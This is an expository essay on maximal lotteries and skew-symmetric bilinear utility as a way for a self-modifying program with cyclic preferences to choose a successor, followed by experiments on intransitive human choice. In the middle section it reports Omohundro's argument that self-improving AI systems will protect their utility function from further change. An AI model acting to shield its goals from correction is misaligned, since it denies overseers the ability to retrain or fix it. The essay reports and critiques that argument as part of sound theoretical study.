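# Maximal lotteries as a way for an agent with cyclic preferences to choose its successor

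## Cyclic preferences, lotteries and self-modification

A maximal lottery is a random choice among several options, with the probabilities set so that the chooser prefers no single option and no other lottery to it. The idea comes from voting theory. A maximal lottery gives an election a result even when majority preferences form a cycle, with most voters preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A. A single agent's preferences can form the same kind of cycle, and the same mathematics then applies.

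Suppose a program can rewrite its own code and has three candidate versions of itself, A, B and C. Comparing them two at a time, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it becomes A, it would rather be C. If it then becomes C, it would rather be B, and as B it would rather be A. More information will not help, since the program may know everything about the three versions and still have cyclic preferences. It could pick one at random, but it would need to settle on the probabilities, and it is unclear whether the result would count as a decision.

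### Preferences and lotteries

A *preference* is a comparison between two options. The program prefers A to B if it would take A when offered only those two. Preferences are *transitive* if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They are *cyclic* if they run in a circle, as the program's do. The *menu* is the set of options available to the agent at a given moment. Here the menu is A, B and C, or just A and B if C turns out not to run. A *successor* is the agent that results when an agent changes its own preferences or decision procedure, so A, B and C are possible successors of the program.

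A *lottery* assigns a probability to each option on the menu, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For example, a lottery could give A and B probability 1/2 each and C probability 0. The options with positive probability, here A and B, form its *support*. Taking A outright also counts as a lottery, with probability 1 on A.

To compare lotteries, the agent needs to know how strongly it prefers one option to another. The *strength of preference* φ(x,y) is a number that is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if it prefers y to x, and zero if it is indifferent. Swapping the options flips the sign: if φ(A,B) = 1, then φ(B,A) = −1. The *expected strength* between two lotteries p and q is the average of φ(x,y) when x comes from p and y, independently, from q:

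φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y), summed over all pairs of options x and y.

If this number is positive, the agent prefers p to q. Suppose all three preferences in the cycle have strength 1, and compare an even lottery between A and B with getting A for certain. The lottery yields A half the time, which scores 0 against A, and B the other half, which scores −1 against A. The expected strength is −1/2, so the agent prefers A for certain.

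The economist Peter Fishburn introduced this way of comparing lotteries, which is called *skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility*. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which every option x has its own value u(x) and φ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). Preferences cannot form a cycle in this case. A cycle among A, B and C would require φ(A,B), φ(B,C) and φ(C,A) to all be positive, but they add up to zero because each value is added once and subtracted once.

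An agent's choices between lotteries determine its strengths of preference, so these are not an arbitrary addition to plain preferences. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, proved that a suitable φ exists exactly when those choices meet three conditions: continuity, convexity and symmetry. Continuity requires that small changes in the lotteries leave a strict preference unchanged. Convexity requires that an agent that prefers both p and q to r also prefer any mixture of p and q to r, with matching conditions for dispreference and indifference. Symmetry amounts to the agent preferring p to q exactly as much as it disprefers q to p. Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry was a testable hypothesis or closer to a convention. Under these three conditions, φ is fixed except for its scale.

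### What transitivity is for

The usual reason for demanding transitive preferences, as Brandl and Brandt point out, is that they guarantee a best option, meaning one to which the agent prefers nothing else on the menu. For finite menus the demand is stronger than it needs to be, since the absence of cycles is enough. (People also cite the money pump: an agent with intransitive preferences, in the recent restatement of *Math for AI safety* (2026), will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer.)

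The program's menu of three successors, A, B and C, has no best option. Adding every lottery over them expands the menu from three separate points to a whole triangle. A, B and C are the corners, and each lottery is a point in the triangle, nearer to a corner the more probable that corner's option is. The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuous and convex preferences always have a best option on a menu of this kind, even if they are not transitive.

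With equal strengths, the best element is the centre of the triangle, the lottery that gives each successor probability 1/3. Compared with A for certain, it scores 0 if it draws A, −1 if it draws B and +1 if it draws C, for an average of 0. Its average against B or C is also 0. Its score against any other lottery is an average of its scores against A, B and C, so it is 0 too. The agent therefore doesn't prefer any other lottery to this one, which makes it a *maximal lottery*. With unequal strengths the probabilities change, but a theorem about games guarantees that a maximal lottery still exists.

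The agent still has the cyclic preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, but once it can choose lotteries over these options, there is a lottery to which it prefers no other. If the menu contains a *Condorcet winner*, an option that the agent prefers to each of the others, the only maximal lottery gives that option probability 1, so the choice involves no randomness.

Maximal lotteries have been rediscovered several times. The Marquis de Condorcet described circular majorities in 1785, and John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for games in 1928. Germain Kreweras combined the two in a 1965 paper, which proposed using a lottery when no candidate beats all the others. Fishburn published SSB utility in 1982 and, independently of Kreweras, proposed maximal lotteries in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*,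 list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, lists other names for the idea, including "game theory method" from voting and "von Neumann winner" and "Nash averaging" from machine learning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses maximal lotteries as a target for training language models on the preferences of people who disagree.

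### The claim that self-modifying agents become maximisers

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough means of acting on it could in principle change its own source code. Omohundro (2008) gave an influential account, in *The basic AI drives*, of whether an agent would want to do this and what it would turn itself into. He argued that self-improving systems will tend to express their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and to act to maximize its expected value. He also argued that they will then protect that function from further change.

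Cyclic preferences are Omohundro's simplest example of what a self-improving system would want to remove from itself. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and never ends up better off by their own standards. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a system that inspects its own design can look for all its weaknesses, and it has an incentive to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. The limit of this process is an expected-utility maximiser.

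The argument assumes that the agent can tell which modification it prefers. Suppose the traveller accepts the whole argument and decides to become a maximiser. Dropping any one of its three preferences breaks the cycle, so it has three possible successors with orderly preferences. One ranks Memphis first, one New York and one Chicago, and each would drive to its favourite city and stay there. If the traveller cares only about where it ends up, it will prefer the Memphis successor to the New York one, the New York one to the Chicago one, and the Chicago one to the Memphis one, so its preferences among the successors are cyclic too. It may well prefer all three to staying as it is, in which case a maximal lottery assigns probability zero to staying as it is, because an option that loses to every other option always gets probability zero. The traveller then has a reason to change, but its pairwise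 preferences alone give it no reason to choose one successor in particular. Until it somehow decides which to become, we can't use Omohundro's claim to predict what it will do.

The gap matters only when the agent reforms its own preferences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* distinguishes this route from two others. Designers or selection procedures may make an agent's preferences more orderly, and orderly agents may outcompete disorderly ones. Neither of these requires the agent's consent, so a training process can break the cycle at an arbitrary point.

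Critics have also doubted that the pressure on the agent is strong. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept that an AI could develop in the way Omohundro describes, but they find the claim that it very probably would much less secure. An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. An agent that is not yet a maximiser need not find small avoidable losses intolerable, as a maximiser would, and it might reasonably fear that the change would permanently deprive it of something it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise allows that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the more basic objection that none of the theorems usually cited states that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated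 strategies, meaning strategies worse than another it could have followed. If that is right, an agent with cyclic preferences has more freedom to stay as it is than Omohundro supposed, though it would still need to reach a verdict before choosing to change.

### Four tests of a stable verdict

A maximal lottery is a candidate for that verdict. How stable is it? There are four things to check.

By definition, the agent prefers nothing to a maximal lottery before the draw, but it is also indifferent between the lottery and each option in the lottery's support. When a maximal lottery is compared with itself, the expected strength of preference is zero, because swapping the two identical sides reverses the sign but leaves the number the same. That zero is an average of the lottery's scores against the options in its support, and none of those scores is negative, so all of them must be zero. The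 program is therefore indifferent between drawing lots and becoming A. The lottery's only advantage over A is that the program prefers C to A and prefers nothing to the lottery.

A maximal lottery is not always unique. If the program were indifferent between A and B and preferred both to C, every lottery on A and B would be maximal, and it would need a further rule to pick one. Such cases depend on exact ties. Brandt notes that the tables of comparisons with more than one maximal lottery have measure zero among all possible tables. Brandl and Brandt (2026) recall in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that in voting, an odd number of voters is enough to rule out multiple maximal lotteries. Even when several exist, the agent is indifferent between any two of them, so they don't form a new circle. A more serious worry is that the lottery is unique only once the strengths of the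 preferences are fixed. Kreweras used only the direction of each preference, which always gives each option in a circle of three a probability of 1/3. An agent that also weighs how strong its preferences are will usually get different probabilities.

Maximal lotteries meet two conditions for consistency when the menu changes, as Brandl and colleagues note. An agent that chooses a lottery from a large menu should still choose it after losing options outside the lottery's support (contraction). An agent that chooses the same lottery from two menus should also choose it from the combined menu (expansion). Adding near-copies of one option also leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. If the program's menu gains a successor B′ that compares with A and C exactly as B does, A and C keep their probabilities of 1/3, whereas a uniform draw over the longer list would cut them to 1/4. This is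 useful for an agent that can produce a thousand trivial variants of any successor. But contraction doesn't apply when the lost option was in the support. If C is removed, the program chooses A for certain, so B's probability drops from 1/3 to zero although nothing about B has changed.

If the draw selects A, the program still prefers C to A, and it can refuse the result if it has not yet rewritten itself. Some uses of maximal lotteries avoid this problem. Brandl and colleagues suggest reading the probabilities as shares of a budget or of time, which requires no draw, or using the lottery for frequent decisions, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch. But the program cannot become one-third A, and it may get to choose only once. Unlike a voter, the program is replaced by what it chooses, which could help. After the rewriting, the agent that might reopen the question is A, which may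 have no cyclic preferences and no wish to become anything else.

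## Three possible successors preferred in a circle

When all three preferences in the circle are equally strong, the only maximal lottery is an even draw. Suppose instead that φ(A,B) = 1, φ(B,C) = 2 and φ(C,A) = 3. The program then prefers B to C twice as strongly as it prefers A to B, and C to A three times as strongly as A to B. The table shows how strongly it prefers each row's successor to each column's.

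| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because the program is indifferent between a successor and itself. Every other number is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, which makes the table a *skew-symmetric matrix*.

"Three times as strongly" means that the program is indifferent between getting A for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. The 3/4 chance of something slightly worse than A balances the 1/4 chance of something much better.

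### Finding the lottery

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a lottery gives to A, B and C. Its expected strength against each successor comes from the matching column of the table:

- against A: 3c − b
- against B: a − 2c
- against C: 2b − 3a

The lottery is maximal if none of these scores is negative, which means that b ≤ 3c, 2c ≤ a and 3a ≤ 2b. Together, these conditions give b ≤ 3c ≤ 3a/2 ≤ b. The chain starts and ends with b, so all its terms are equal. Then b = 3c and a = 2c, and since the probabilities add up to 1, c = 1/6. The maximal lottery gives A probability 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and no other lottery on this menu is maximal.

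Against A, this lottery has a 1/2 chance of B, which loses by 1, and a 1/6 chance of C, which wins by 3, so the two cancel out. Against B, a 1/3 chance of winning by 1 cancels a 1/6 chance of losing by 2. Against C, a 1/3 chance of losing by 3 cancels a 1/2 chance of winning by 2. An even draw no longer works because it scores 2/3 against A but −1/3 against both B and C, so the program would rather become B for certain than draw evenly.

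In any circle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of preference between the other two. Here the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, because φ(B,C) = 2, φ(C,A) = 3 and φ(A,B) = 1. The rule holds in general because, with these strengths as weights, the lottery scores zero against every option. Against A, B contributes −φ(C,A)φ(A,B) and C contributes φ(A,B)φ(C,A), which sum to zero. The same cancellation happens against B and C.

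The program's strongest preference is for C over A, yet C gets the smallest probability and B, which has no part in that comparison, gets the largest. If φ(C,A) rose from 3 to 30, C's probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/33 and B's would rise to 30/33, because C would beat A by so much that a tiny chance of C offsets a large chance of B, which loses to A only slightly. A would remain twice as likely as C.

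In the triangle of lotteries, those that the program ranks equal to A lie on a straight line through corner A, and B and C have similar lines through their own corners. All three lines cross at the maximal lottery. According to *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* (Brandl, 2018), Fishburn's symmetry condition means that the indifference lines either meet at a single point, which may be outside the triangle, or run parallel. They meet strictly inside the triangle only if the preferences form a circle. They run parallel if φ(A,B), φ(B,C) and φ(C,A) add up to zero, as in ordinary expected utility.

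### Why a maximal lottery always exists

With three options, we can show that a maximal lottery exists without using a general theorem. If some option loses to neither of the others, choosing it for certain is a maximal lottery. If every option loses to another, the three must form a circle, and the rule above gives the probabilities.

If the program prefers x to every other option, x is a Condorcet winner and gets probability 1 on a menu of any size. Against x, a lottery scores zero when it yields x and a negative number when it yields anything else. Its average score is therefore negative unless x has probability 1, so no other lottery can be maximal. The choice can be random only when every option loses to something or when several unbeaten options tie. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* uses the term "generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix" for a table in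 which every option loses to something.

Four or more options can form several overlapping circles, and the usual proof for that case uses a game. Two players each secretly name an option from the menu. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x,y), where a negative amount means that the first pays the second. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. It is also *symmetric*, since swapping the players' roles makes no difference. The players may name their options at random, so a lottery over the menu is a way of playing the game.

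By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a *value* v. The first player has a lottery that wins at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second has a lottery that keeps the first player's average winnings at or below v.

In a symmetric game, v must be zero. If v were positive, the first player would have a lottery p that wins at least v on average against any lottery, including p itself, but φ(p,p) = 0. If v were negative, the second player would have a lottery that makes the first player lose on average whatever the first player chooses, but the first player could choose that same lottery and break even.

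The minimax theorem therefore guarantees a lottery p with φ(p,y) ≥ 0 for every option y. The score of p against any other lottery is an average of these numbers, so it is also at least zero, which makes p a maximal lottery. The second player is only a device for checking p against every option that might be better.

Von Neumann's original proof of the theorem was long and difficult. Brandl gives a shorter one, which also helps to explain how many options a maximal lottery usually contains. For any odd number of options, the part of the table that compares them with each other is a skew-symmetric matrix of odd size. Such a matrix always has determinant zero, because exchanging its rows and columns leaves the determinant the same but also reverses its sign. Some set of weights, not all zero, therefore scores zero against each of these options.

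Some of the weights may be negative, in which case they aren't probabilities. Brandl fixes this by splitting the menu into two groups and reversing every preference between options in different groups. The right split makes all the negative weights positive, along with any negative scores against the remaining options. So every odd-sized set of options gives a maximal lottery, though perhaps for a table with some preferences reversed. A menu of n options has 2^(n−1) odd-sized sets and the same number of possible splits. Brandl shows that no two sets lead to the same split, except perhaps in tables with exact numerical coincidences. Each split must then belong to exactly one set, including the split that puts every option in one group and so leaves the agent's actual table unchanged. A limiting argument covers the tables with coincidences.

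The 1-2-3 menu has four sets with an odd number of options: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. If nothing is reversed, all three options get positive probability. Reversing both of A's comparisons makes B the Condorcet winner, reversing both of B's makes C the winner, and reversing both of C's makes A the winner.

### Larger menus

Thirty options have more than 500 million odd-sized sets, so checking every one would be impractical. *Linear programming*, a standard method for finding numbers that meet a list of conditions, avoids this search. It works when each condition only adds up multiples of the unknowns, as is the case in finding a maximal lottery. The unknowns are the probabilities, and for each option there is one condition, which is that the lottery must not lose to it.

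Suppose the program has a fourth possible successor, D. It prefers A to D, D to B and D to C, each with strength 1. With d as the probability of D, the conditions are:

- against A: 3c − b − d ≥ 0
- against B: a − 2c + d ≥ 0
- against C: 2b − 3a + d ≥ 0
- against D: a − b − c ≥ 0

The probabilities must also add up to 1, and none may be negative. The solution gives A and C probability 1/5 each, D probability 3/5 and B probability 0. This lottery scores 0 against A, C and D, and 2/5 against B. Solving most zero-sum games requires finding the value as well as the probabilities, but here the value is known to be zero, so any lottery that meets the conditions is a solution.

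Brandl points out that the time needed to find a maximal lottery grows only polynomially with the size of the table, which matters because it would be strange to expect players to use lotteries that nobody could find in practice. The same holds for a program with limited computing power. Comparing the possible successors may well be harder for it than finding the lottery, because a thousand successors make 499,500 pairs.

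The rule for three options also has a counterpart on larger menus. If five options all have positive probability in the only maximal lottery, the probability of option 1 is proportional to the size, ignoring the sign, of

φ(2,3)φ(4,5) − φ(2,4)φ(3,5) + φ(2,5)φ(3,4).

As before, the strengths of option 1's own comparisons don't appear in its share. They affect option 1 only by changing the other shares and by helping to determine whether it gets a positive probability at all. Quantities of this kind are called *Pfaffians*. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) gives Irving Kaplansky's test for whether a menu has a single maximal lottery that gives every option a positive probability. It does if and only if these quantities alternate in sign when the options are taken in order. On the 1-2-3 menu they are φ(B,C) = 2, φ(A,C) = −3 and φ(A,B) = 1, so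 the menu passes the test.

### A tie with every option in the support

A maximal lottery always ties with the options in its support. On the 1-2-3 menu, it scores zero against A, B and C, so it also scores zero against every mixture of them. The program therefore doesn't strictly prefer it to anything on the menu, but for every other lottery there is an alternative that the program does strictly prefer.

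An agent with ordinary expected-utility preferences could ignore this distinction, because anything as good as a best option is itself a best option. The program cannot ignore it, because it is indifferent between A and the lottery, and between the lottery and C, yet prefers C to A with strength 3.

Whichever successor the program picks outright, it will prefer another, but the margin varies. It prefers C to A by 3, B to C by 2, and A to B by only 1. A program that disliked drawing lots might therefore pick B, which is also the most probable result of the draw. But the pick with the smallest margin against it is not always the most probable result. If φ(B,C) were 3 and φ(C,A) were 2, B would still have the smallest margin against it, but the maximal lottery would give A probability 1/2 and B only 1/3.

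Game theorists face a similar puzzle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. But if my opponent shows heads half the time, heads and tails do equally well for me, so I have no reason to randomise, let alone evenly. Critics add that real players don't seem to randomise.

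The economist John Harsanyi proposed an answer in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973), which treats the payoffs in the table as approximations. Suppose each player also has a slight liking for heads or tails, equally likely to be either, which the other player can't observe. Each player then has a strict reason to show the side they like, so neither randomises, but each still faces heads half the time. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost every equilibrium in random strategies is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the private disturbances shrink to zero.

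Harsanyi's account doesn't carry over well to the program. A slight extra liking for A would break the tie between A and the lottery but leave the much stronger preference for C over A in place. Small changes in the strengths of the preferences also leave the circle intact, so the maximal lottery still contains all three successors. Harsanyi's player can safely pick heads because the opponent doesn't know what he has picked. The program does know what it has picked, and if that is A, its own preference for C counts against the choice. Harsanyi's account would suit a large population of slightly different programs, each choosing the successor that does best against the others' choices. About a third of them would become A, half B and a sixth C, with no program drawing lots.

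Brandl offers another kind of reason, which concerns the rule a player follows across many games. He proves that a rule must always select the strategies that the minimax theorem provides if it meets four conditions:

- It ignores the payoffs of actions that are not available.
- It gives the other actions the same probabilities however many exact duplicates of one action there are, and it doesn't matter how the duplicates share theirs.
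- It never selects an action that does worse than another whatever the opponent does, even after ruling out the opponent's own inferior actions.
- If it selects the same pair of strategies for the two players in two games, it also selects that pair when a coin toss is about to decide which game they will play.

The result holds even when only symmetric games are considered, so a rule that tells the program to become A must break one of these conditions in some game. This gives the program a reason to adopt the lottery as a policy, but the reason is weaker if the program will rewrite itself only once and may not care how its rule would have handled other menus. The third condition also assumes an opponent who reasons about the game, which the program doesn't have.

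### When there is only one maximal lottery

The chain of inequalities showed that the 1-2-3 menu has only one maximal lottery. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) proves that a menu's maximal lottery is unique if every number off the diagonal of its table is an odd integer. This condition is not necessary, because the 1-2-3 table contains a 2 and its maximal lottery is still unique.

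There is a short way to see why odd numbers help. Brandl shows that a table can have several maximal lotteries only if some even-sized group of options has a part of the table with determinant zero. For two options, this means that the agent is indifferent between them. For four options, it means that

φ(1,2)φ(3,4) − φ(1,3)φ(2,4) + φ(1,4)φ(2,3) = 0.

If all the strengths are odd, the left-hand side adds or subtracts three odd numbers, so it is odd and can't be zero. The same argument works for six options, which give 15 odd terms, and for eight, which give 105.

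The condition for four options can hold even when the agent is not indifferent between any two of them. Suppose another successor, E, replaces D. The program prefers E to A, E to C, and B to E, each with strength 1. The old lottery of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 on A, B and C scores −1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6 = 0 against E, so it is still maximal but ties with an option outside its support. Whenever this happens, a theorem of T. E. S. Raghavan that Brandl uses guarantees another maximal lottery that includes the tied option. Here that lottery gives A, B and E probability 1/3 each. Every mixture of the two lotteries is also maximal, so E can have any probability from 0 to 1/3.

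In the four-option counterpart of the triangle, these maximal lotteries form a line segment. In general they form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Brandl and Brandt note that in voting the corners have rational probabilities. The same is true whenever the strengths are whole numbers.

Exact coincidences like this are rare, but near ones matter too. The maximal lottery is unique both when φ(B,E) is 1.01 and when it is 0.99, but in the first case E gets nothing, while in the second E gets about 1/3 and C gets nothing. A program that can't measure its own preferences to two decimal places wouldn't know which lottery to use. Choosing the wrong one would be a small mistake by the program's own standards, since that lottery loses only to E in one case and only to B in the other, each time by less than 0.01. However, the two lotteries can lead the program to become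 different successors.

### How many options get a positive probability

A unique maximal lottery always has an odd number of options in its support. The lottery must score zero against each of those options, which for an even number of options requires the kind of coincidence just described. With two options, for example, if the program prefers A to B, any lottery between them that gives B a chance loses to A. The program therefore never has reason to choose randomly between two successors unless it is indifferent between them or one of the coincidences holds.

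The usual size of the support depends on how orderly the preferences are. Suppose the strengths on the three-option menu stay at 1, 2 and 3, but a fair coin decides the direction of each preference. Two of the eight possible results are circles, and the other six have a Condorcet winner, two for each successor. Each of the four odd-sized sets of successors is therefore the support with probability 1/4.

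Brandl proves that this pattern holds on every menu. With n options, each odd-sized set is the support with probability 1/2^(n−1). The theorem covers any random table that meets two conditions. The table must almost always have a unique maximal lottery, and, however the options are split into two groups, reversing every preference between the groups must give an equally likely table. One example is a random *tournament*, in which all strengths are 1 and a coin toss settles each pair. David Fisher and Richard Reeves worked out this case in 1995.

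Each option is in exactly half of the odd-sized sets, so on average half of the options get a positive probability. With five options, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 5/16, the chance that exactly three options get a positive probability is 10/16, and the chance that all five do is 1/16. With ten options, there is a Condorcet winner about 2% of the time, and exactly five options get a positive probability almost half the time. With thirty, there is a Condorcet winner in about one in 18 million tables.

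Preferences that come from voters' rankings are much more orderly than random ones. Brandl and colleagues simulated several kinds of electorate with up to 30 alternatives and found that the maximal lottery gave a positive probability to fewer than four of them on average. Even if every ranking is equally likely, a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time with seven alternatives, compared with 11% in a random tournament of the same size. Similarly, a program whose preferences mostly follow an order, with a few circles, would probably draw among only a few successors, while one whose preferences had no order would draw among about half of its possible successors.

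## People whose preferences run in a circle

The strengths of preference in the 1-2-3 menu were given. A real agent's strengths have to be inferred from evidence such as its choices between lotteries, and researchers know the most about how people make those choices. Many economists doubt that people have cyclic preferences, and attribute the apparent cases to mistakes or to changes of mind between questions.

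### Three gambles that beat one another

The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed in 1959 that three uncertain quantities can form a circle in which each is likely to exceed the next. Here is an example with three gambles, each of which has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3
- Y pays £10, £10 or £10
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5

The gambles are independent. X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15, which happens with probability 2/3. Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5, which also happens with probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (probability 1/3), or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3 (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total probability of 5/9. Someone who always takes whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

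This *probable-winner* rule produces a circle among the gambles even though the person's preferences among sums of money are orderly. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, treat this circle as Condorcet's circular majorities within one person, with the possible combinations of prizes in place of the voters.

### A test with a hundred students

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the paradox to design gambles that might produce cyclic preferences, whether or not people follow the probable-winner rule. They wrote ten sets of three, including X, Y and Z above, and added a control set modelled on the gambles of earlier experiments. The riskier gambles paid more on average. Y pays an average of £10, X £11 and Z £12.33, so someone who cared only about the average would rank them Z, X, Y.

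A hundred undergraduates at the University of Warwick answered 33 questions, each a choice between two of the gambles. They then ranked the three gambles in each set, did an unrelated task, and repeated all the choices and rankings. At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the gamble they had chosen in it for cash.

Three pairwise choices can come out in eight patterns, two of which are circles, so a student who clicked at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. On the ten sets built to the recipe, 26.5% of the patterns were circles, against 6% on the control set. Because that average is close to the random rate, it is little evidence of circular preferences by itself. The share ranged from 18% to 59%, with X, Y and Z at the top, and every student chose in a circle at least once.

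Most of the circles also ran in the opposite direction from the one in the paradox. The students whose preferences among X, Y and Z formed a circle typically preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z.

### Slips, changes of mind and real circles

Butler and Pogrebna used the repetitions to check for noise. In 366 of 1,000 cases (a hundred students times ten sets), a student gave the same three answers both times, whereas random answers would have produced about 125 such cases. Circles made up 117 of the 366, or 32%. They were more common among the repeated patterns than among all patterns, but should have been rarer if most circles were mistakes. The set with X, Y and Z accounts for 26 of the 117. Without it, the share of circles still rises, from about 23% of all patterns to about 27% of the repeated ones. The 51 students who changed their answers least also gave more circles than the other 49,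 averaging 6.2 against 4.6 out of a possible 20.

A person may also always have an orderly ranking, but not always the same one. Suppose that for each question someone draws one of the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY at random. They will choose X over Y two times out of three, and the same goes for Y over Z and Z over X. Their three choices will form a circle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, and no other mixture of rankings gives a higher probability. Changing rankings could therefore account for the average of 26.5% but not for the 59% on X, Y and Z.

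The students' rankings of all three gambles provide another check. Anyone who ranks Y first at any given moment also ranks Y above Z, so Y can't come first more often than it beats Z. But the students chose Y over Z in only 35.5% of pairwise choices and put Y first among the three 48.5% of the time. A ranking can't be circular, so a student with circular preferences had to reverse at least one choice to rank all three gambles. Reversals between Y and Z were by far the most common, and 97 of the 129 choices of Z over Y were reversed in the rankings.

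Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argued that tests based on the overall share of choices can mislead, because a group can look circular when its members disagree but none of them has circular preferences. His model assumes that each student has a true pattern of preferences, which may be circular and stays the same in both rounds, and some chance of answering each question by mistake. He estimated how common mistakes were from how often students answered the same question differently in the two rounds. He found convincing evidence of circular preferences in three of the eleven sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students truly had the circular pattern opposite to the probable-winner one. The average over all eleven sets was 18%.

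The 51% figure is for X, Y and Z, a set the model fits badly. Thirty-three students showed the circle in the first round but not the second, while only 13 did the reverse. Ranking the gambles between rounds may have led some students to settle on an order. Nobody showed the probable-winner circle in both rounds on this set. Birnbaum rejects the rule as a description of how people choose. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that there is better evidence for circles in the other direction.

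A second study, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), found far fewer circles. Birnbaum gave students four of the same sets online and asked each student every question 60 times over 30 short sessions. Of the 22 students whose answers he analysed, 20 had an orderly pattern most of the time, though seven showed statistically significant circles at least some of the time. He estimated that circles made up 14% of the true patterns, compared with 44% for the same four sets in the earlier data. One student followed the probable-winner circle about 95% of the time. Another made mostly orderly choices at first, then switched to that circle in the last third of the sessions, perhaps after discovering a rule.

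Circular preferences therefore seem to be real in some people, but how common they are depends heavily on the gambles and the setting.

### Do people want to draw lots?

Butler and Pogrebna didn't offer their students a lottery over the three gambles. Other experiments have tested whether people like to randomise, but only between two options. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) asked people the same questions several times, either far apart or in a row with a warning that the question would repeat. Most people varied their answers in both cases.

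The subjects were 80 students in Los Angeles, who chose between lotteries over tokens worth five cents each. In six of the ten pairs, one lottery was clearly better, and the other four pairs were hard. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 otherwise, while the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. When questions were repeated far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the same question came three times in a row, 71% still did, almost always on the hard pairs. They weren't thinking again each time, since their second and third answers to a hard question took a median of two seconds.

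Agranov and Ortoleva also sometimes let students pay one token for a coin flip to choose between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Of the students who varied their answers when the same question was repeated in a row, 79% later said they had done so deliberately, and most of these mentioned hedging or diversification. Only one of these questions counted for payment, so varying the answers amounted to drawing lots between the two lotteries and didn't let a student collect from both.

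The pattern persisted when the experimenters changed the stakes or the type of choice. With stakes ten times as high, half of a group of 26 students varied their answers. So did 34% in a choice about when to receive money and 42% in a choice about how to share it. A later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), reports similar results from many other experiments.

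The cause of the variation is less certain. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that tastes that shift from moment to moment, even between identical questions, would also produce it. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations in *Motivating Mixtures* and found that most of the mixing comes from random variation in people's choices, and only a little from a stable preference for mixtures. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the original pattern in *Beyond Noise* and linked it to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes.

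Even if these people do want to randomise, their reason differs from that of an agent who uses a maximal lottery. The agent does so because every single option loses to another, and a maximal lottery only ties with its possible results. A student who pays for the coin seems to prefer the coin flip to each of the two lotteries. That would violate Fishburn's convexity condition, under which someone who prefers an option to both p and q must prefer it to every mixture of p and q. The coin flip is itself such a mixture, so the student would have to prefer it to itself.

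### Reading strengths off choices

In Fishburn's theory, an agent's choices between lotteries reveal its strengths of preference if they meet the conditions of continuity, convexity and symmetry. He put continuity and symmetry in terms of mixtures that are exactly as good as some other lottery:

- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. No option is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
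- **Symmetry.** Suppose the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and q is exactly as good as a coin toss between p and r. Suppose also that a lottery giving p with probability λ, and otherwise r, is as good as a coin toss between p and q. Then a lottery giving r with probability λ, and otherwise p, must be as good as a coin toss between r and q.

For an agent with ordinary expected utility, λ in the last condition is always 3/4. Fishburn allows other values, as long as the agent uses the same one at both ends of the scale.

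His theorem is that an agent meets these two conditions and convexity exactly when some φ, unique except for its scale, represents its choices.

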